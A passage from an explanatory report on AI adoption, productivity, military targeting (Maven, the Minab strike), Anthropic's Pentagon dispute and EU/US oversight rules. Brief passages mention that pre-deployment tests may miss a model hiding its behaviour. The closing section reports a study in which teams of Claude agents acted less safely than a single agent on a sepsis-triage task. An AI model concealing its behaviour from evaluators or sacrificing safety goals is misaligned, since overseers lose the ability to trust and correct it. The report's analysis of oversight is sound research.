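Allen thinks differences in firm size explain much of the gap between 18% and 78%. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. However, weighting the Census answers by employees closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points. Most of the rest probably comes from differences in who answers and what they count as use. Allen suggests senior executives may feel pressure to report that they use AI, while businesses answering the Census Bureau may think only of substantial use. He treats 78% as an upper bound on workers' access to AI tools, which seems the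 safest reading.

In the Census working paper, 57% of firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and two thirds used it only to help with tasks rather than take them over.

### Hours of work

Respondents to the Real-Time Population Survey who used generative AI in the past week estimate how much longer the same work would have taken without it. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, put the saving at 2.2% of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.4% at the end of 2024. AI assisted with 6.3% of hours, according to the FRED Blog. In a 40-hour week, that is about two and a half hours of assisted work and 50 minutes saved, averaged over users and non-users.

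Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026. Nine percent said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Another 24% said it saved them at least one hour, so the answers imply an average saving of at least 2.4% of a 40-hour week. The sample was not random, and people may overestimate their savings. But Bick and colleagues' figure may be too low, because the highest answer they offer is "more than 4" hours.

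Health care shows why business use and hours saved need separate measures. In early October, 27.6% of health and social-care businesses used AI, above the national average. But only 26% of workers in that sector told Lazer and colleagues that AI saved them an hour a week, compared with 74% in information and technology.

The hours saved also give a rough estimate of how much AI could have raised productivity by speeding up individual workers. Productivity growth depends on the increase in the share of hours saved, which rose from 1.8% to 2.2% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Even if workers turned every saved minute into equally valuable output, that increase would have added only about 0.4 percentage points to productivity growth. This estimate leaves out new products, and probably much of the work that agents do unattended.

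Some of the saved time seems to go into more work. At workplaces where almost everyone used AI, 66% of workers said their employer had expected more from them since it became available, compared with 25% at workplaces where only a few people used it.

### Output and profit

American output per hour outside farming was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, revised up from a first estimate of 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is slightly above the average annual growth of 2.2% since 1947 and well above the 1.5% average between 2007 and 2019. The Bureau divides an index of output by an index of hours worked, so its figures can't separate AI's contribution from other causes of growth.

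Productivity grew much faster in the latest quarter, at an annual rate of 4.9%, the highest since 2020. Non-financial corporations produced 5.0% more per hour than a year earlier, which might be an early sign of gains from AI at large companies. But manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the year, and the Bureau first estimated the quarter's productivity growth at 3.6%, so a single quarter is weak evidence.

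Surveys of companies show smaller effects than surveys of workers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people around the world, carried out in May and June for the consulting firm McKinsey. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI, and 80% of those who used it themselves said it made them more productive. But 37% credited it with any increase in their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, and 6% said it had brought significant value and accounted for at least 5% of profit. McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it has no obvious reason to understate the gains.

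*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Last winter, 95.7% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

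The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, less than half a percentage point a year. Such forecasts may be too high. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% reported in 2026 that it had.

### Similar models, different results

Companies that can buy the same models get very different results from them, which is what we would expect if organisation matters as much as Narayanan and Kapoor think. The differences correlate with workflow, training and management, but the evidence comes from surveys rather than randomised experiments.

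The largest difference between McKinsey's 92 "high performers", the respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of profit, and the other 1,429 was in workflow. Nearly three-quarters of high performers said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with only a quarter of the others. About 16% of respondents who reported a redesign were therefore high performers, compared with about 2% of the rest, but most of those who reported a redesign still did not credit AI with at least 5% of profit. High performers also spent more on AI, and a company that has rebuilt its work around AI may be readier to credit AI for its profits.

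Training is associated with a smaller difference. Among the 9,065 AI users in the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 83% of those with formal employer training saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of those without it. This may partly be because employers train the people whose work suits AI best.

In Gallup's survey, employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI use were 1.7 times as likely to use AI at least a few times a week, and 8.7 times as likely to strongly agree that it had transformed how their organisation worked. The first figure is more believable because it concerns how often people use AI. Some people tick "strongly agree" more often than others, which would inflate the second.

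The Census working paper compares firms rather than workers, and finds that firms using AI in more functions and tasks perform better commercially. Broader use may improve performance, or successful firms may have more money for experiments.

These comparisons fit the view that how work is organised matters, but they can't show how much a redesign would add at a typical firm. They also suggest that few organisations have tried one. In May, only 14% of employees in organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work got done there. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports for Gallup that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but that most see no change in how they collaborate. This looks more like adding AI to existing work than reorganising work around it.

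### Why the gains are still small

One explanation is that organisations are the bottleneck. McKinsey's figures on agents, AI systems that carry out several steps of a task by themselves, give this some support. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of respondents whose organisations used agents beyond the pilot stage rose from 27% to 40% at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at 22% at smaller companies. Both groups could buy the same models, so better models alone can't explain the difference. But smaller companies have less to reorganise, so if reorganisation were the main obstacle, they should have adopted agents faster. Their main problem may be a shortage of money or skilled staff.

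Another possibility is that the models have only just become good enough. McKinsey's survey closed on 8 June, the day before Anthropic released Fable 5. The quarterly series on hours saved also ends in June, and Lazer and colleagues finished their survey on 11 August. The figures on profit and hours therefore do not measure the effects of models released since the summer. At OpenAI, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed unaided doubled between March and October. If similar gains in ordinary office work came a few months later, profits would still have looked flat in June.

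Late or incomplete statistics are the weakest explanation for the small gains up to mid-2026, because workers report saving only about 2% of their hours, and that figure doesn't depend on company accounts. Such statistics could still hide gains. The large revision to the third-quarter figures shows that early estimates can be badly wrong, and a company that spends this year retraining its staff may not see the benefit until next year.

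Finally, the gains may be large but confined to a few firms. If firms that produce 6% of the economy's output became 10% more productive and the rest did not improve, national productivity would rise by only 0.6%. The uneven savings among workers make this plausible. Concentrated gains combined with slow change elsewhere seem to best explain the evidence up to the summer, but that evidence is too old to rule out a recent improvement in what the models can do for ordinary firms.

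These explanations lead to different expectations for the next two years. If the past year's pace continued, about 40% of American businesses would use AI by mid-2028, and AI would save about 2.9% of working hours. The table uses those figures as a rough baseline.

| Main reason for small gains so far | What to expect by mid-2028 | Figures that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations change slowly | Business use near 40%, but time saved still below 3% of hours and little change in the share reporting higher profits | Gains at firms that redesigned their work, compared with firms that did not |
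| Models have only just become good enough | Time saved above 5% of hours, with gains even at firms that changed little | Hours saved, and agent use at small firms |
| Statistics lag | Higher estimates of productivity growth for 2025 and 2026, even if time saved grows no faster | Revisions to productivity, and later profits at firms already using AI |
| A few firms gain first | Leading firms pull away, and averages rise as they win customers | The gap in productivity between firms in the same industry |

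The share of businesses using AI could reach 40% under any of these explanations, so we can't use it to choose between them. It is fairly predictable over short periods, though. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and about 9% were using it by the end of June. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20% to 23% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the share using it had risen above 23% by October.

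Researchers would learn more by comparing firms that rebuild their work around a model with firms that merely add it, especially if they randomly chose which firms got help with the redesign. National productivity growth that stayed above 3% for two years would be evidence against slow adoption, but only if other causes, such as an investment boom, couldn't explain it.

Even the simplest of these series is hard to keep consistent. On 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Willison hopes the note will prevent confusion. If it doesn't, the next apparent change in adoption may only mean that some business owners didn't realise the new term covers the chatbots they use.

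## Military use and the supplier's limits

The surveys of AI adoption mostly cover civilian work. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in 2026 the US military used AI to help choose targets in a war. This is surprising if high-stakes institutions adopt AI slowly because they fear mistakes, since armed forces' mistakes kill people and they should be among the slowest to adopt it.

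Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, argues that armies do not follow the civilian pattern Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Sullivan teaches law at the US Military Academy at West Point and wrote the article in a personal capacity. Narayanan and Kapoor had already treated military AI as an exception, so the article challenges their view less than its title suggests.

### Why armies may adopt AI faster

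An army that delays adopting AI may face an enemy that adopted it sooner, whereas a hospital usually loses little by waiting a year for a better tool. Nobody knows how much of an advantage AI will give, so commanders prepare for the worst case and move early. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy calls integration a race in which "speed wins", and treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". Units whose exercises make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their resources, an order nobody can give to a whole civilian industry.

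Military buyers can also use classified purchases and "urgent needs" rules to move faster. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The contracts let it try four competing suppliers at once, with taxpayers bearing the loss if one fails.

AI that helps an army find targets faster can lead to many more civilian deaths, even if every strike is lawful. Sullivan reports that AI tools called Lavender and Habsora helped Israel's army go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. Outsiders don't know how accurate the tools were. Under the law of armed conflict, commanders must weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage separately for each strike. If they struck every target and accepted an average of one civilian death each time, 50 targets a year would mean 50 deaths in a year, while 100 a day would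 mean 3,000 in a month, and every strike could still be legal.

Secrecy makes errors harder to correct. A judge can notice when a chatbot invents a citation, but few outsiders can check a classified targeting system, and the army may never learn who was in a building. Sullivan cites military research that attributed about half of civilian-harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. Those errors predate today's AI, but AI could repeat them.

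Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that buying AI and issuing it to staff is only adoption, the third of their four stages, and that reorganising an army around it will still take decades. The Pentagon's threat to review resources suggests that many units would otherwise have been slow. Its vetting of Anthropic for a top-secret clearance took 18 months. Sullivan's most striking examples come from Israel and Ukraine, which were at war, and armies at peace may change less quickly. Armies also suffer some of the harm when AI fails, since an unreliable weapon can get their own soldiers killed.

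That reply seems right about reorganisation, but it is not very reassuring, because an army can use AI to strike many more targets long before it fixes the records and procedures the AI relies on.

### Maven and the strike on Minab

Maven, a system from the data company Palantir, shows satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen. Image-recognition software marks possible targets, such as vehicles and buildings. Staff can turn a mark into a proposed target, match it with a weapon and send it to a commander for approval. A language model such as Claude can search and summarise reports, answer questions about a site, or help describe and rank proposed targets. It is unclear which of these tasks, if any, Claude performed for particular strikes in Iran.

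The American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had shared the work evenly, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets in advance, so they may have had much longer to check them, but some of those checks may have been old.

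One of that day's strikes hit a girls' school in the town of Minab. Newsweek reports that it killed about 120 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission put the death toll at 157 and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

*Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Shafirko, 2026), a Russian state television report, relays the most specific explanation, which comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Years before the war, an American analyst studying possible targets noticed changes at the site, which the United States had classed as military. The analyst recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official targeting database, so the information never reached commanders. Russian state television has an obvious interest in American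 mistakes, though the account fits what US officials have told other news organisations.

| Possible cause | Public evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Old intelligence | Officials and Bloomberg's sources describe an outdated record | The official findings, which would confirm or correct this |
| Ignored warnings | Officials blame them, and an analyst had noted the change | Whether anyone ignored the note or simply never saw it |
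| Reliance on AI | Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site | Whether staff would have caught the error without Maven |
| Claude | Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time | Whether Claude had any part in this strike |

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true in the narrow sense that Maven accurately displayed what was in the database. But if it recommended a site without making clear how old the information was, that would be a serious design weakness.

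Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). The US military has also said that humans make the final calls. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had done so at Minab, but this was an informed guess, not evidence. Even if he is right, human approval would have offered little protection here, because a person looking at the same outdated record could easily approve the same target.

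As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the results of an independent investigation into the Iran school strike, Newsweek reported. The investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that lawmakers demanded the results on 13 July.

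If Bloomberg's sources are right, a more capable model would probably have made the same mistake unless it could see the analyst's note. A link between the two databases might have prevented the strike without any AI. Sullivan and his opponents are each half right, because the Pentagon seems to have been quick to use AI but slow to fix the systems around it.

### The quarrel over two limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person's decision.

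Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026) sets out Anthropic's reasons for limiting military use of Claude. The company thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic's terms already allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations.

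Anthropic could not directly enforce either limit. It supplied its models through partner companies and could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it had no direct way to know whether anyone broke the limits. It also could not alter a model or shut it down after the Pentagon had installed it.

On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Hegseth said that if the company refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

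Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, even ones unrelated to military work, but gave the military up to six months to replace Claude. According to Sullivan, the military reportedly used Claude to help launch the attack on Iran less than 24 hours later. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that he thought they were "very close".

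OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Lin's ruling mentions a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on, and an internal memo in which Amodei called the layer "safety theater". Amodei was criticising a rival, so his remark is weak evidence about the deal. A technical safeguard could in principle be stronger than Anthropic's limits, because it could block a forbidden use rather than just prohibit it. But Hegseth's January order presumably applied to OpenAI too, and a safeguard protects much less if the customer can insist on removing it for any lawful use.

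### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product to deny its function |
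| Ruling | Designation unlawful, as were the wider bans | Designation lawful, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the government later dropped that claim and relied instead on the risk that Anthropic would corrupt a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

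The appeals court in Washington thought future versions of Claude were enough to justify the supply label. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". The Pentagon has to replace its models as they age, and Anthropic's training determines how the replacements behave. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the 2018 law doesn't require bad intent.

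Both courts have a point about the technology. Anthropic can't switch off a model the Pentagon already has, but the Pentagon depends on Anthropic for the next one. However, it depends on every AI supplier in the same way. Anthropic differed by refusing to accept a contract term, and the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law was not meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

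Frazier (2026) makes a related criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling although Congress's own words point to different threats. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

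*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar Claude from defence work. The Pentagon can't enforce Hegseth's broader order against all business with Anthropic, because Judge Lin blocked it.

### Who should set the limits

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a government whose wars they oppose, but not a company's chief executive. If every software supplier could forbid the uses it disliked, their combined restrictions might determine what an army could do.

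Michael said that Anthropic's leaders proposed in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a limit. That would be a terrible arrangement during a missile attack, when permission might come too late. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations, and Amodei publicly acknowledged that the Pentagon, rather than private companies, makes military decisions.

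One argument for letting a supplier refuse some military uses is that people and companies don't normally have to sell things for purposes they think are wrong. Another is that a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails. A contract that allows "any lawful use" also protects people only as well as the law does, which may be poorly if the technology is new and officials interpret the law in secret. The risk of AI-enabled coups is a further reason to want some people outside the chain of command who can refuse.

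These principles conflict less than the dispute suggests. Anthropic can decline to sell Claude for certain uses, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers, and Lin agreed that it was free to do so. The Pentagon could reasonably have ended the contract over the two limits. Hegseth's ban on unrelated business is much harder to defend, because it did nothing to give elected officials control over military policy and seems designed to ruin a company for refusing. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

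The Washington ruling weakens the supplier's right to refuse, even without that wider ban. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

Anthropic's two objections also raise different kinds of questions. Whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon is partly a technical question, which the Pentagon and Anthropic could investigate together. Congress has a better claim than either Hegseth or Amodei to decide how far the government may use AI to watch its own citizens, because that is a political question.

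### What might have changed events

Contract terms would probably not have prevented the strike on the school. Neither of Anthropic's limits applied if a person approved the strike, and its policy permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence. A requirement to keep records and report serious incidents to Anthropic might at least have let the company find out whether Claude was involved. Better terms could have helped more with the contract dispute. If the two sides had agreed in advance on how to end the contract, with a notice period long enough to install another model, the Pentagon would have had less reason to fear a sudden loss of service.

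**Rules on human judgement** need to specify what the person must check. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It concerns autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it does little about software that recommends targets for ordinary weapons. A rule that someone must confirm each building's current use from recent images might well have prevented the Minab strike. At an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 125 analysts one eight-hour day, which seems feasible before a planned attack. Checking targets that appear during the fighting would be much harder. Research on human oversight also gives reasons to doubt that people reliably catch a machine's mistakes.

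Testing before fielding already happens, but it mostly covers the model. Cloud companies and the Pentagon evaluate each new version of Claude with prompts that imitate real work. These tests could reveal that a model refuses legitimate requests, though perhaps not that it hides its behaviour. They would not reveal that a database lists a school as a military site. To find that kind of error, the Pentagon would have to test the whole process, for example by checking a random sample of old targets against recent images. If 2% of the entries were wrong, a sample of 200 would have about a 98% chance of including at least one, which would alert the Pentagon to the problem before the first strike.

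Having several suppliers gives a government bargaining power and a fallback. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns, which makes the designation look even less necessary. But having several suppliers also weakens the ethical limits any one of them sets. If each of four suppliers had an independent 50% chance of refusing a particular use, the chance that all four refused would be only about 6%. Switching models would not have helped at Minab if every model drew on the same outdated record.

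Reporting to legislatures is too slow to stop a particular strike, but it can make a repeat less likely. While the findings on Minab remain secret, Congress can't tell whether the Pentagon has fixed the gap between its databases. Section 3252 required Hegseth to explain his designation of Anthropic to congressional committees, but his letters did not describe what milder measures the Pentagon had considered. If he had been required to report before the designation took effect, with time for the committees to object, they might have noticed that omission while the Pentagon and Anthropic were still exchanging drafts.

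## Rules for civilian organisations that use AI

Civilian organisations that use AI have more detailed rules to follow than armed forces do. Most of these rules leave the choice of model to the organisation and govern how it uses the model. They also rely heavily on a person who can overrule the AI, a safeguard that may have done little at Minab.

Suppose a government agency decides 100,000 benefit claims a year. It wants an AI system to read each application and recommend approval or refusal, and a caseworker will sign every decision. A European agency would come under the EU AI Act, which also gives the European Commission its powers over model developers. An American federal agency would come under memos from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which don't cover states' own programmes.

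### Europe's duties on deployers

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants, assessing loans and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. It divides those duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, here the agency using it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to build the system so that human overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

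The agency must then find overseers who have the competence, training, authority and support that the European Commission's *Article 26* requires. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell claimants that AI is helping to decide their claims. If the agency controls the data that go into the system, it must make sure they are relevant and representative enough.

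The EU's AI Act requires public agencies to assess how most high-risk AI systems could affect people's rights before first using them. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists what the assessment must cover: how and how often the agency will use the system, whom it may affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The agency must send the results to a national regulator but doesn't have to wait for approval. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that these requirements are a minimum and that national authorities may demand a stricter assessment.

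None of these three articles binds the agency yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Euronews (2025) reported in November that the Commission wanted to delay them, and the EU agreed to the delay in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons: technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

| System | Duties apply from |
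|---|---|
| Benefits, recruitment, credit and other listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems for public authorities, if the design has not changed significantly | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The last date gives agencies an incentive to install systems early. An agency that installs a system in November 2027 and does not change its design has until August 2030 to comply, while one that installs a newly designed system in January 2028 must comply at once.

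The July amendments also weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now need only take measures to support that understanding. The stricter requirement for competent overseers is unchanged. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the delay doesn't affect the Act's bans or most of its transparency duties, which have applied since August 2026.

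### What American agencies must do

Federal agencies already have to follow similar rules. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to important government services. Having a caseworker sign the decision doesn't by itself take a system out of this category. But an agency might claim that the AI's recommendation was only one of many considerations, and so not a principal basis.

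Before using a high-impact system, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment covering the expected benefit, the quality of the data, the costs and the possible harm. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, offer timely human review and a chance to appeal. It had until April 2026 to document these steps, and must stop using any system that doesn't comply.

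An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements if it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, agencies must now publicly disclose waivers, which the Biden administration's version did not explicitly require.

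OMB's companion memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers purchases. Agencies must bring together staff with expertise in areas such as law, privacy and technology, and judge early whether the use will be high-impact. Where practicable, they should try products in conditions close to real use. Contracts must permanently bar the supplier from training commercial models on the agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent.

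OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued in December, adds to the earlier memos without replacing them. It requires agencies to write the administration's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality into their contracts for language models, and to give staff a way to report outputs that violate those principles. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB extends it. It does little for the accuracy of benefit decisions, because a neutral model can still misread a payslip.

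### The claims system from purchase to appeal

| Stage | European agency, once the duties apply | American federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Before buying | Few direct duties, but it should get the provider's instructions and check that the system is in the EU database | Assemble the team, judge whether the use is high-impact, try the product, settle data rights |
| Before use | Assess effects on rights, register the use, choose overseers, inform affected staff | Test the system, write the impact assessment, get it reviewed, sign for the risk |
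| During use | Monitor results, keep logs, tell claimants about the AI | Monitor results, retrain operators, take feedback from the public |
| After an error | Suspend a system that presents a risk, report serious incidents, handle complaints | Offer human review and appeal, fix the system or stop using it |

Suppose that four months after launch, a caseworker notices that the system misreads one hospital's medical form and has wrongly recommended refusing 300 claims. The European agency would have to suspend the system and tell the provider and the regulator if it had reason to think the system posed a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It would have to report a serious incident immediately. Under the Act, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights is a serious incident, so a pattern of discrimination would probably qualify, but a few miscalculated payments might not.

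An American claimant could ask for human review, probably through the agency's existing appeals process. But neither Article 26 nor OMB's list of minimum practices expressly requires the agency to find everyone else with the same form and reopen their claims. Doing so would help people who never appeal more than any improvement to the appeals process would. The agency would need records to do this, and six months of logs may not be enough if the error takes a year to discover.

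### Approval before sale

In some sectors, a regulator has to approve a product before anyone can use it. In the EU, independent bodies assess the riskier medical devices, and from August 2028 they will also check whether AI in those devices meets the AI Act's requirements, for example on data and human oversight. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before sale. It can also approve a plan for later changes to a device's AI, so the manufacturer doesn't need a new review for each change in the plan.

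The July amendments limited the European checks somewhat. AI that only makes a device more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. The Commission can also drop AI requirements where device law already protects patients equally well. Manufacturers can keep selling designs that were on the market before August 2028 without meeting the new requirements, as long as they don't change the designs significantly.

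Approval is good at keeping bad products off the market, but it can't establish that a device will work in every hospital. A hospital still needs to test a product on its own patients, as the failure of Epic's sepsis tool showed. The duties on deployers are partly meant to ensure this.

No outside body has to approve the benefits system before sale. Of the uses the AI Act lists as high-risk, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, may need an independent assessment. For benefits, local testing probably matters more than outside approval, because eligibility rules differ between countries and change often.

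### Does the caseworker catch the mistake?

Fraud findings at Michigan's unemployment agency give a rough idea of how much human involvement reduces errors. From 2013 the agency used an automated system, MiDAS, to find fraud. Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, reports that a later state review found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings MiDAS made alone were wrong. Where staff had some part in the decision, 44% of 22,589 findings were still wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human involvement may not explain the whole difference. A system like this wouldn't count as AI under M-25-21 if it followed only hand-written rules.

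Experience doesn't make people immune to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
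| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the benefits system were wrong on 5% of claims, it would make 5,000 errors a year. About 2,700 of these would get through if caseworkers corrected errors at the rate of the most experienced radiologists, and about 4,000 at the rate of the least experienced. Caseworkers might do better, since approving or refusing a claim is a simpler choice than rating a mammogram, but they might also have less time. Checking every claim for ten minutes would take over 16,000 hours a year, or about nine full-time staff. Checking each for two minutes would take about two staff, so the agency would save more money by giving caseworkers less time to check.

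*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies can make a faulty system look acceptable. Green proposes that agencies show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and get public approval for it, before they adopt a system.

The EU AI Act recognises automation bias but relies mainly on making overseers aware of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, a provider can add an on-screen warning, but the agency using the system sets caseworkers' daily quotas, which can affect how carefully they check its output.

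Some changes seem to improve oversight. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer errors from relying too much on automation when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that make people think before they see or accept the AI's answer, for example by having them decide first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's answer did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an agency that chose products by staff satisfaction might well end up with less effective software.

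An agency can also test its own oversight. For example, it could slip 200 test claims with known errors into the ordinary queue and count how many the caseworkers catch. If they caught 60, the true catch rate would probably be between 24% and 36%, and the agency would know that a signature on each decision was not enough. Neither the AI Act nor M-25-21 specifically requires such a test, but it would cost little and provide the kind of evidence Green asks for.

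### When AI agents work in teams

The agency might buy a team of AI agents instead of a single system, with one agent reading medical evidence, another calculating income and a third drafting the decision. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that such a team can act less safely than one agent running on the same model.

In the main experiment, Claude models had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They had 400 synthetic patient records to learn from and 100 for the final test, 28 of which came from patients with sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases would cost at least $1,445 a patient on average. Because the software couldn't meet both goals, the models had to choose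 which one to sacrifice.

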